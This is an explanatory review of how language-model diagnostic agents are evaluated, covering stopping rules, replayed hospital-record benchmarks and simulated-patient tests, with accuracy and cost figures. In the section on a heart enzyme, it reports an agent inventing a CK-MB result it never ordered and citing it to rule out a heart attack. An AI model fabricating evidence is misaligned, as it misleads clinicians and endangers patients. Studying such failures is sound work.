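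On the MIMIC-CDM abdominal-pain records, training raised LA-CDM's average accuracy across the four diseases from 64.5% to 81.3% and cut the cost of tests from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. The penalty for tests influences the agent. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues made a blood count extremely expensive, the agent ordered one in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%. But a model of the same size that was trained to diagnose from all the available results reached 92.8% accuracy. Its tests cost almost three times as much, and many would be unnecessary in practice, but the gap in accuracy suggests that LA-CDM often stops before it has the evidence it needs.

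LA-CDM cannot defer, because its prompt lists the four possible diseases and requires a final diagnosis. In one failed case that Bani-Harouni and colleagues report, the model became highly confident in the wrong disease too quickly, requested tests that do not exist and gave its diagnosis without a reason. The stopping rule is also part of the model's weights, so a hospital that wanted a more cautious agent would have to retrain it, whereas with MoBayes the hospital would change one number.

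### Stop, continue or defer

CROS, the system in *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026), can hand a case to a clinician, an option that LA-CDM and the four published protocols lack. It is a separate controller added to an existing agent. At each stage, the agent proposes a diagnosis and a next test, and CROS decides whether to accept the diagnosis, run the test or defer to a clinician.

When an agent can defer cases, measuring its success requires both selective error and coverage. Selective error is the share of wrong diagnoses among the cases the agent diagnoses itself, and coverage is the share of all cases it diagnoses itself. An agent that diagnoses only the 1% of cases that are easiest for it may have a selective error of zero and still be useless, because it defers the other 99%.

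CROS has two parts. The first is a ranker, a conventional statistical model trained on past cases to estimate the risk that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong. Its inputs include the agent's probability for each disease, the stage of the case and the number of missing results. The second is a rule that accepts the first diagnosis whose estimated risk is below a set limit, and defers if none has qualified by a set stage. Wu and Rus compare 130 combinations of risk limit and final stage to find the lowest-cost one that keeps error low and coverage high, rather than solving the full stopping recursion. Their main version, CROS-Mix, assigns each case at random to one of three such rules, in proportions chosen to minimise cost.

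The test used the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, divided among nine diagnoses. Of these cases, 1,100 were used for development, 367 for checking the finished rule and 367 for a final evaluation. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LA-CDM's method.

### Testing a stopping rule

The check tests whether the rule will keep selective error at or below 25% and coverage at or above 70% on future patients. CROS-Mix diagnosed 280 of the 367 checking cases (76.3% coverage) and got 51 of those 280 wrong (18.2% selective error). Both figures are within the limits, but a rule that would miss the limits on future patients could get such figures by luck.

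If the true error rate were exactly 25%, one would expect 70 errors in 280 diagnoses. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of 51 or fewer is about 0.0043. If the true coverage were exactly 70%, one would expect about 257 diagnoses out of 367, and the chance of 280 or more is about 0.0044. The rule has to pass both tests, so the larger probability must fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it does by a wide margin.

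This test makes no assumption about the quality of the ranker; a poor one would produce a rule that fails. It does assume that the checking cases resemble future patients and that the developers settle on the whole rule before they see the correct diagnoses. If they try several rules, they also need a stricter cut-off, since one may pass by chance. With 12 rules, the simplest correction lowers the cut-off to about 0.0042, so a result of 0.0044 would narrowly miss it.

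Wu and Rus did not meet the condition about seeing the diagnoses, because they had looked at the labels of both the checking and the evaluation cases during earlier development. They say that their results are exploratory and certify nothing. The limit is also lenient, since a hospital would hardly accept an agent that is wrong in one diagnosis out of four.

### Better deferral, hardly any testing

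In the evaluation, CROS-Mix had a selective error of 16.9% at 78.8% coverage, while the agent's own stopping decisions gave 30.8% error at full coverage. This comparison overstates the benefit of CROS, because any sensible way of deferring the hardest fifth of cases would reduce the error. The other rules that Wu and Rus ran on the same cases are a fairer comparison.

| Stopping rule | Selective error | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses, share of all patients | Tests per patient |
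|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose from the history alone | 28.3% | 100% | 28.3% | 0 |
| Agent's own stopping | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% | 1.53 |
| Agent's own stopping, deferring when confidence is low | 23.2% | 77.4% | 18.0% | 1.53 |
| Lowest-cost rule | 20.2% | 85.0% | 17.2% | 0 |
| CROS-Mix | 16.9% | 78.8% | 13.3% | 0.68 |
| All 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 34.3% | 12 |

Deferring on low confidence lowers the agent's error to 23.2% at nearly the same coverage as CROS-Mix. The remaining improvement of about six percentage points comes from CROS. Much of it is probably due to the ranker, which detects wrong diagnoses far better than the agent does. The ranker's AUROC for this task was 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the agent's highest disease probability and 0.552 for its stop score. The stop score was close to chance, so the agent's decision to stop gave almost no information about whether its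 diagnosis was right.

Surprisingly, the lowest-cost rule in the table orders no tests, yet it makes fewer errors than the agent's own stopping with deferral. CROS-Mix averages less than one test per patient. These results therefore provide a lot of evidence about when to hand over a case but very little about when to stop testing, because testing barely helped this agent. Its error rate was 28.3% with the history alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all twelve.

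At each stage, between 62% and 79% of the tests the agent ordered had no result in the record, so the experiment doesn't show that tests make diagnosis worse. Only 13.4% of the evaluation cases had a CT result, for example. The harness returned a message when a result was missing, and a long list of these messages may well make a small model less accurate. A hospital that ran the tests would give the model results to use. Some histories also revealed the answer. Disease names or their synonyms appeared in 79 of the 367, and CROS-Mix's error rose slightly, to 18.4%, when Wu and Rus removed them.

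The cost comparison depends on the price of a deferral, which Wu and Rus set at 10 units, slightly less than a CT scan at 12. CROS-Mix is cheaper than the agent's own stopping only while a deferral costs less than about 22 units. A deferral could easily cost more than that in a clinic with no specialist on site.

The method was also unstable. Wu and Rus repeated the design process 20 times, dividing the development cases differently each time. In five runs no mixture of rules met the design targets, and only six runs produced a mixture that passed the check. A simpler version with a single rule passed in 15 runs. These results come from one hospital's records and one training run of one small model, so the error rates are weak evidence about current frontier models, though the binomial test itself would work for any of them.

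Even a properly conducted test would only check the average error rate across patients. Of the patients it diagnosed, CROS-Mix got 3 of 85 wrong among those with appendicitis, 9 of 18 among those with diverticulitis (an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall), and all 10 among those whose abdominal pain had no specific cause. A hospital could set a separate limit for each disease, but it would need many more cases. With only 10 patients in a group, even 10 correct diagnoses would not show that the error rate is below 25% at the usual 0.05 significance level, because the p-value would be about 0.06.

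## Tests on replayed hospital records

CROS could only use results that the hospital had already recorded, and several larger tests of diagnostic agents work the same way. The evaluators take a real hospital admission and show the agent only what the doctors knew when the patient arrived. The harness releases each recorded finding only when the agent orders the matching test. At the end, the evaluators compare the agent's diagnosis with the hospital's discharge diagnosis.

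Researchers call this a gated evaluation, as opposed to one that gives the agent all the information at the start. Its main advantage is that the findings come from real patients, with gaps and contradictions that published case reports usually leave out. The examples here are two tests, MIMIC-CDM and EDBench-CP, and the evaluation of an agent called MIRA. All three use MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one hospital in Boston, so any peculiarities of that hospital affect them all.

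### Llama 2 and abdominal pain

MIMIC-CDM, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because the agents tested on it ran on versions of Llama 2. All 2,400 patients had one of four diseases: appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager and colleagues tested three models, once with all the findings given at the start and once with the models ordering them. When the models had to order the findings, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM.

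Part of the reason is that the models skipped basic steps. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, but WizardLM asked for one in only 63.9% of cases. OASST ordered pancreatic enzymes, a necessary test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis. All three models often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan, although imaging was the most useful source of information for every disease except pancreatitis. Such diagnoses are premature conclusions in the sense used for agents, because the evidence is missing from the log.

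More tests might not have helped these models much, because they often misread the results. Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat laboratory values with their normal ranges and asked whether each value was low, normal or high. The model recognised only 26.5% of the low values and 50.1% of the high ones.

Format failures were also common. Besides the faulty orders described earlier, the models requested a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. Two medical versions of Llama 2 could not follow the instructions well enough to attempt the gated task. Minor changes in wording also affected diagnoses. When the models were given all the findings, asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 percentage points and raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points.

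Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the same patients and beat the models by 16 to 25 points. The doctors had all the findings at the start, so this comparison doesn't measure how well they would do on the gated task.

### Chest pain in EDBench-CP

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, present a much harder test with newer models. Their test, EDBench-CP, contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain, all by patients the hospital then admitted. They did not select the cases by disease, and the 94 most common diagnoses account for half of them. They ran ten models with publicly downloadable weights on 400 of the cases.

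The agent starts with the triage record and the patient's account of the symptoms. The only written history in the database dates from discharge and often reveals the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrite each history as a doctor could have written it when the patient arrived. The model removed test results from 8,356 histories and diagnoses from 4,754. It sometimes marked a text as clean but left the revealing sentence in place, so Wu and colleagues also used ordinary code to check every rewrite.

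At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and then either one line that begins with "ACTION:" or a list of diagnoses that begins with "DIAGNOSE:". It can request past medical history, a physical examination, vital signs, an ECG, blood or urine tests, or imaging. The harness reports the price of every order. It releases repeated measurements one at a time, so a second troponin result requires another order. If a reply contains neither an action nor a diagnosis, the harness sends a reminder, and after three such replies it ends the case. Each case is limited to 20 steps, and the harness requires a diagnosis at the last one.

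Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the agent's reasoning. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning the agent had named the cause of the chest pain as its primary diagnosis. In 139 of the 400 cases the cause was time-critical: a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs), an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the main artery) or a collapsed lung. An agent that scored 1 or 2 on one of these cases had missed the time-critical cause.

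These are the results when the models received the ECG as a written report:

| Model | Mean score | Time-critical cases missed | Median turns | Orders that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | 4 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | 6 | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | 25.9% | 8 | 60.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | 34.5% | 7 | 39.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | 7 | 27.3% |
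| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | 6 | 17.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | 7 | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | 6 | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | 6 | 44.6% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | 45.3% | 8 | 33.2% |

The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in only about half of the cases, and even the safest model missed about a quarter of the time-critical diagnoses. Medical training did not help, and showing the models the actual ECG trace left most scores nearly unchanged.

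The accuracy figure depends a lot on who grades the diagnoses. Wu and colleagues had a doctor and the judge model score the same 400 diagnoses from an earlier run. The doctor counted 58.5% as correct, while the judge model counted 46.0% under its first set of instructions and 54.8% under the final one. The share of missed time-critical cases varied by only 2.2 points across the three gradings, so it is more dependable than the accuracy figure.

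The setup may also favour Qwen3.8-27B, because it wrote the patient histories and Wu and colleagues used its diagnoses to adjust the judge's instructions. Its lead over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is small enough that either factor could matter.

### Usable orders, repeated orders and early conclusions

Format failures were rare in EDBench-CP. In 211 of the 4,000 text-only cases (5.3%), the agent made a request that the harness could not carry out. Most of these requests were medically reasonable but outside the action space, such as calling a consultant, giving treatment or waiting before a repeat measurement. Others named tests that the harness did not offer, mainly stress tests and coronary angiography, and the rest were malformed. The Llama 2 models made faulty orders far more often. The two harnesses count errors differently, but that does not explain such a large improvement.

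A more common problem was that agents kept ordering a test after the harness returned a message that no result was available. Some models did this until they reached the turn cap. Hulu-Med was the worst, with 1,969 orders for missing results in 400 cases. In the cases where it reached the cap, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for a test missing from the record, usually a CT angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels). Its orders cost an average of $1,131 per patient, while ordering everything in the record once would have cost $608.

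These orders were all correctly formatted, so schema validation would have accepted them. A gate that rejects repeat orders after the harness has reported that no result exists would stop the loop. In a real hospital a repeat order would usually produce a result, so this failure is partly a product of the replay. But it could still happen in a hospital if a scanner broke down and the agent kept requesting it.

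Other agents stopped too early. In the heart attack cases they got wrong, agents had typically seen one troponin result when three were available. Wu and colleagues also found agents making the error from the chest-pain example, taking a single normal troponin result as proof that the heart was fine. Some then failed to order the CT angiogram that would have shown a clot or a torn aorta.

Agents were more accurate on diseases that a single test can settle. They ordered a CT angiogram in 77% of the pulmonary embolism cases and were right in 84% of those, compared with 44% when they did not order one. Across all ten models, accuracy was 74.8% for pulmonary embolism and 42.0% for diseases of the heart's arteries, where the diagnosis often depends on how a value changes over several hours. The prompt may have contributed to the lower accuracy, since it told agents not to order every test and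 to prefer the cheapest one that distinguishes between the leading diagnoses.

### A heart enzyme that nobody measured

One of the published transcripts contains both a premature conclusion and a fabricated result. A 60-year-old woman with kidney failure came in with chest pain, and her first troponin was 39 times the upper limit of normal. Kidney failure can raise troponin permanently, so what matters is whether the value is still rising. Qwen3.8-27B wrote "Need to see if it's rising", but then ordered a chest X-ray and never repeated the troponin test.

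In the next turn it wrote that her CK-MB, another blood marker of heart damage, was normal. Her blood work had not included CK-MB, and the agent had never ordered it. The final summary listed the invented result as one of four reasons for ruling out a heart problem. After five steps the agent diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain, but the woman was having a heart attack. When Wu and colleagues gave the same model her whole record at once, it made the correct diagnosis.

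The output format didn't require a CK-MB value. The model made one up in free text while arguing for a conclusion it already favoured, so removing the mandatory blocks would not have prevented it. The judge could not catch the invented value because it received only the list of diagnoses. Comparing the agent's text with the log would have revealed it immediately. This single case doesn't show how often models invent test results, but it shows that a fairly recent model can invent one and then rely on it.

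### Choosing tests and interpreting them

An agent with a low score may have ordered the wrong tests, or it may have ordered the right ones and misread them. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues ran each model under two more conditions. In the blind condition, the model had to diagnose the patient from the arrival information alone. In the full-information condition, it received every finding in the record at once. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the gated agent achieved:

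share achieved = (gated score − blind score) / (full-information score − blind score)

For example, a model that scores 2 blind, 3 gated and 4 with full information has achieved half of the possible improvement. Most of the ten models achieved between 40% and 80%. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 64%, but Gemma-4-31B achieved only 27%, even though its full-information score was close to the best.

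Gemma obtained at least one result from 73% of the types of evidence in each record, compared with 52% for Qwen3.8-27B. Lingshu obtained the most, 75%, and had the lowest score of all. These figures make it less clear that Gemma reads results well but orders the wrong tests. It may still have missed a few decisive tests or the later values of a repeated one. It may also reason worse over a long exchange than over a single complete document, which would be a separate problem from ordering tests or reading results.

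The full-information condition also reveals which tests the original doctors chose. They ordered a CT angiogram for only 18% of the patients in the dataset, so its presence in a record is already a hint that they suspected something serious. But the model could write at most two sentences of reasoning in that condition, which may have lowered its score.

In 45% of the gated cases that a model got badly wrong (a score of 1 or 2), it also got the diagnosis badly wrong with the whole record. Better test ordering alone would probably not have prevented these failures. About 40% of them came from the two most common errors, which were diagnosing too much and fixing on one striking finding, such as an abnormal blood value or signs of heart failure. Some cases were impossible to solve from the record, for example because the decisive test took place at another hospital.

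In the other 55%, the model did better with full information, so the way it gathered evidence probably contributed to the failure. The 55% is an upper estimate because each model went through each condition only once, and some of the improvement may be chance.

These results mean that a stricter stopping rule could prevent at most about half of the serious errors. Requiring a second troponin test ensures that the agent has the result, but the agent can still give a reason to disregard it.

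### Four doctors from Hangzhou

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The doctors used the same harness, with buttons in place of written orders. Their mean score was 2.70, and they missed 33.6% of the time-critical diagnoses. On the same 307 cases, with the ECG traces included, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.41 and missed 24.8%. The doctors spent a median of $613 per patient, compared with $105 for the model.

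This is weak evidence that the models are better than doctors. The physicians read machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar program, and Wu and colleagues translated the physicians' short Chinese diagnoses into English for grading. The physicians spent more partly because scans are cheap and quickly available in China, while the test used American prices.

The doctors also may not have tried very hard. Of 377 completed cases, Wu and colleagues discarded 70 in which the doctor had taken fewer than two actions or had finished in under 30 seconds. One doctor completed 55 of these. The discarded answers scored only 1.80 on average, and including them would have lowered the doctors' mean to about 2.5.

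Each physician also saw a different set of patients, and individual physicians missed between 25.6% and 50.0% of their time-critical cases. One of the better physicians missed 26.1% of the time-critical diagnoses among their patients, and the model missed 43.5% of the same diagnoses, though there were only 23.

### MIRA, an agent that works inside the record system

MIRA, the agent described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, did far better. Its diagnostic accuracy was 88.9% when its developers tested it on 574 emergency cases from the Boston database, covering eight diseases. Its task is also broader, since it interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and requests operations.

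MIRA has an unusually large action space. It can choose from 246 blood values, 176 microbiology tests and over 85,000 procedures. For most orders, the agent selects from fixed lists. An imaging order, for example, needs one of 16 types of scan and one of 19 body regions, plus a free-text note for the radiologist. The list of procedures is so long that the agent first has to call a search tool, which returns up to ten valid names.

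MIRA's stopping rule relies on a planning tool that lists next steps. The agent is instructed to call this tool after the interview, follow its suggestions, and call it again before closing the case. This gives the agent a chance to notice a missing test, but a language model writes the plan, so the check is not enforced in code. The planning prompt calls for a comprehensive list of blood tests, which encourages the agent to be thorough, while MedAction's shorter prompt encourages its agent to be less thorough.

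In a typical case, MIRA left out half of the blood tests in the hospital record, while board-certified doctors working on the same case left out 71%. Many of those tests were probably routine, so leaving them out isn't necessarily a mistake. The doctors' scan orders matched the record better than MIRA's in 46 cases and worse in 22, but the doctors also ordered more scans that were not in the record.

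The comparison with doctors is stronger than the one in EDBench-CP because MIRA and the doctors diagnosed the same 311 patients with the same tools and the same simulated patient. MIRA was right and the board-certified doctor wrong in 48 cases, and the reverse happened in 18, which gives MIRA a lead of about 10 percentage points. Against a second group, made up of doctors with mixed experience, the counts were 64 and 14, a lead of about 16 points.

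The evaluation tests for premature conclusions less thoroughly than these numbers suggest. The harness returns only the earliest measurement for each type of test, so an agent cannot check whether a troponin is rising, and the evaluation cannot detect agents that would have forgotten to check. MIRA's developers also removed a very small number of cases in which essential evidence was missing from the record. This is fair to both the agent and the doctors, but such evidence is sometimes missing for real patients.

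It also provides little evidence about fabricated results. The tool for admitting a patient has only one field, for a short diagnosis, so the final answer has no place for supporting evidence. The closest check for invented content compared MIRA's list of the drugs patients were already taking with the hospital's own list. After a doctor excluded drugs that MIRA was newly prescribing, 99.6% of the remaining drugs were on the hospital's list.

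In an example that MIRA's developers publish, however, some of the doses and frequencies for those drugs are MIRA's own suggestions, because the hospital record did not give them. A later reader could easily mistake such a dose for what the patient takes at home. These are not fabricated test results, because no test is involved. The form did not require MIRA to supply them, since other entries in the same example have empty fields.

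### Why the scores differ

| Test | Cases used | Diagnoses among the cases | Models | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 | 4 diseases | three versions of Llama 2 | 54.9% |
| EDBench-CP | 400 | 3,389 labels in the full dataset | ten open-weight models | about 50% |
| MIRA | 574 | 8 diseases | one agent | 88.9% |

Scores in the last column do not improve from Llama 2 to Qwen3.8-27B, probably because EDBench-CP is much harder than MIMIC-CDM. An agent can do fairly well on MIMIC-CDM by recognising four diseases with well-known signs, whereas chest pain has dozens of common causes and often no clear one. The most common discharge diagnosis in EDBench-CP is "chest pain".

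The standards for a correct answer differ too. In MIRA's evaluation, any diagnosis in the right disease group counts as correct, so "possible cholecystitis" alongside gallstones counts as cholecystitis. The EDBench-CP judge would not give full credit for confusing two types of heart trouble, such as a small heart attack and unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood flow without lasting damage). Time-critical diseases make up 35% of the 400 test cases but only 16% of the full dataset, so the 50% is not an estimate of accuracy among ordinary chest-pain patients.

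None of these scores shows what the strongest closed models of late 2026 can do. In 2024 the data agreements for the Boston records barred researchers from sending the records to the servers of companies such as OpenAI, so Hager and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves. Wu and colleagues also ran all ten of their agents on their own machines, and the largest has 109 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their judge was a closed model, but it received only diagnoses and a billing code. MIRA's base model was already outdated when the paper came out, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

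PhysicianBench included a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the benchmark has only 100 cases and tests a different skill, carrying out clinical tasks in a record system. EDBench-CP would not detect a failure like the missing referral described earlier, because its judge is given only the diagnoses.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Replayed records contain no results for tests that the hospital never ran. When an agent orders one, EDBench-CP reports that no result is available and still charges for the order. This affected between 11% and 60% of orders, depending on the model. Some of those orders were surely wasteful, but others may have been better care than the patient received, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Qwen3.8-27B's low figure may mean that it orders sensibly, or only that it predicts well what doctors in Boston order.

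The gap makes stopping rules particularly hard to test. About 26% of the EDBench-CP records contain fewer than two troponin results, so an agent given the two-troponin rule from the chest-pain example could never satisfy it in those cases. The agent would reach the turn cap and look worse than one that guessed after a single test, although the rule would work well in a hospital, where staff can draw more blood.

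An empty reply also shows the agent that the original doctors did not order the test, which is why SDBench's designers dropped such replies. The discharge diagnosis also depends on those doctors' choices. If they missed a clot because they never scanned for it, an agent that correctly suspects one gets a low score.

The harness can also return findings from the wrong point in a patient's stay. When the agent in the CK-MB case asked for a physical examination, it received one recorded after the woman had left the emergency department, when she was sedated and on a breathing tube. Until then, the agent had been treating a patient who could talk. It explained the tube as a way to protect her airway and kept its diagnosis.

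## Tests on simulated patients

A language model that plays the patient and the laboratory can produce a result for any test, which avoids the gaps in replayed records. Evaluators start from a document with a known diagnosis, usually a published case or an exam question. They show the agent a sentence or two and let it ask for the rest.

In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues build many of their patients from questions in the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 sorts the contents of each question into a structured file, which the researchers check by hand. A patient model gets the history and symptoms from this file, a measurement model gets the examination findings, and a moderator model gets the correct diagnosis, which it compares with the agent's answer at the end.

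Published cases contain no confidential records, so researchers can also test closed commercial models on them. But a language model may invent some of the findings, and whoever wrote the opening description already knew the diagnosis.

### From exam question to conversation

By November 2023, language models had reached 90.2% on the licensing exam. On AgentClinic cases built from the same kind of question, the best of 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diagnosed 62.1% correctly. GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 2 Chat 4.5%. Some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their exam accuracy, and a model's exam score only weakly predicted how accurately it diagnosed in conversation.

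This drop overstates how hard it is to gather evidence, because the agent in the simulated clinic has to name the disease without the exam's multiple-choice options, which always include the correct answer. A model could therefore lose accuracy even if it collected every finding. Three physicians working under the same conditions averaged 54%, but the margin of 28.5 points either way is too wide to tell whether they did better or worse than the models.

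Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in accuracy at a cap of 10 interactions, described earlier, to missing information. If they are right, the harness caused the premature conclusions by requiring a diagnosis before the model had enough information. They suggest that accuracy dropped slightly at 30 interactions because the model had to process a longer text. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones handle long texts better, so the best cap for a current model could well be higher.

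A limit of ten turns also means different things in different harnesses. AgentClinic counts exchanges with the patient and the test equipment, while SDBench lets an agent order a dozen tests in one turn. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a simulated encounter that ends after ten turns, or earlier if the agent calls the tool for admitting the patient. The agent's developers had already excluded several candidate models, some for malformed tool calls. Excluding them is sensible when choosing a model for a hospital, but the accuracy results therefore leave out the models with the worst format failures.

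The agent's score also depends on which model plays the patient. With GPT-4 as the doctor, the agent correctly diagnosed 52% of cases when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral, an open model, did. Schmidgall and colleagues think that GPT-4 gives more detailed replies as a patient. Real patients vary far more than these models do, so a score from one cooperative simulated patient probably overstates how well the agent would do with real ones.

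They also tried to induce the thinking that leads doctors to close a case too early by telling the doctor agent to act as if it had a cognitive bias, such as giving too much weight to a recent case. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29%, and in some of its failed conversations it fixated on the recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms. GPT-4 lost at most 4 percentage points, but it sometimes refused to act biased. In the tests of gender bias, it openly rejected the instruction in 25 of 215 conversations. Its small loss is therefore weak evidence of whether it would fixate on a diagnosis without being told to.

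### SDBench and a simulated panel of doctors

SDBench is a harder test because its cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for their difficulty and teaching value. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on a lung image and a haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. The agent has to get everything else from the Gatekeeper.

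The Gatekeeper runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and has the entire case file, including the diagnosis. It withholds any finding that would prove the diagnosis until the agent orders the exact test that produced it. Another OpenAI model, o3, grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians who regraded 112 answers mostly agreed with o3 and judged it too strict in four of the five disagreements.

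Nori and colleagues tested ordinary models with the minimal prompt described earlier, and also their own system, MAI-DxO, running on o3. The costs are estimates based on one American health system's price list.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
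| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors who debate each step. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and updates it after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. Because the model is checking its own output, this check cannot guarantee that a test order is valid.

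The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, gives a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, a separate call to the model tracks the spending, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing their price. The most expensive version runs several panels on the same case and has another panel choose the final answer. There are also two restricted versions, one that answers from the opening description alone and one that can ask questions but not order tests.

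The combined panels cost $4,787 more per patient than the budgeted panel and are 5.6 percentage points more accurate, which works out to about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether this is worth paying depends on the disease, since missing a cancer may harm the patient far more than missing a diagnosis that would not have changed the treatment much.

One case shows that an agent can settle on a diagnosis too early even after a lot of testing. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the whole work-up cost $795. A rule requiring a minimum number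 of tests would not have helped o3, because it lacked the patient's answer about hand sanitiser.

Nori and colleagues believe that the panel prevents premature closure, based on reading cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. They found that o3 tended to stick to its first impression, while the panel looked for contrary evidence. But their main comparison is between the whole panel and a minimal prompt, so it does not show which of the five roles helped. The minimal prompt also does not mention cost, so some of the savings might come simply from telling o3 that tests are expensive.

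The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, mostly by improving the weaker ones. For o3 without a budget, the improvement was only 3.3 points and not statistically significant, whereas switching from GPT-4o to o3 without the panel added 29.3 points. Yesil (2026) also concludes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that the underlying models account for most of the performance. For a strong model, the panel's main demonstrated benefit is avoiding unnecessary tests.

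### The doctors in the comparison

The physicians scored 20% under difficult conditions. The 21 participants were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years of experience. In practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases and their answers are published online. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

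The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. That difference does not explain the gap, since the models tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain their scores.

The journal *Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study on 22 October 2026. According to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalists who could consult reference materials. Yesil gives a range of 22% to 36% for the physicians, and the lower figure is presumably for those without such materials. If so, the ban on looking things up accounted for a substantial part of the original gap, but MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate as the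 doctors who could look things up.

Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the system also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions. This matters because the journal cases include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint. An agent that looks for a serious disease in everyone would do well on them, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. The selection of cases also favours long work-ups. In ordinary practice, many patients with a headache need no scan, and an agent that stops early will often be right.

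### Poor hypotheses and early stopping

VivaBench, a benchmark modelled on medical students' oral exams, helps distinguish agents that stopped too early from those that never thought of the right disease, which an accuracy score cannot do. Among the agents' failures, a language model counted 348 cases of poor hypotheses, 291 of premature closure and 90 of inadequate investigations (48%, 40% and 12% of these 729 failures).

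These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels and the categories overlap. For example, an agent that never considers a blood clot has no reason to order the scan that would reveal one, and it will stop as soon as the other possible diagnoses seem settled. One grader could label this a poor hypothesis and another could label it premature closure. Graders could see from the log that the scan was missing, but not why the agent stopped.

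In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 case descriptions, presenting each case in stages. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far.

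Rao and colleagues combine five skills, including these two, into one score by plotting them as the corners of a polygon and measuring its area. A single weak skill lowers this score much more than it would lower an average. On an ordinary five-spoke chart, the area as a share of the maximum is the average of the products of neighbouring scores. A model that scores 0.9 on four skills and 0.2 on the fifth averages 0.76, but its polygon covers only 0.56 of the maximum area.

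This pattern makes early stopping particularly risky. A model that reaches the right diagnosis with all the findings may still have a poor list of possible diagnoses halfway through, and an agent uses that list to decide whether to order another test and which one. If the list omits the true disease, the agent may be confident only because it isn't considering the correct diagnosis. High accuracy on complete cases is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be accurate when it chooses its own stopping point.

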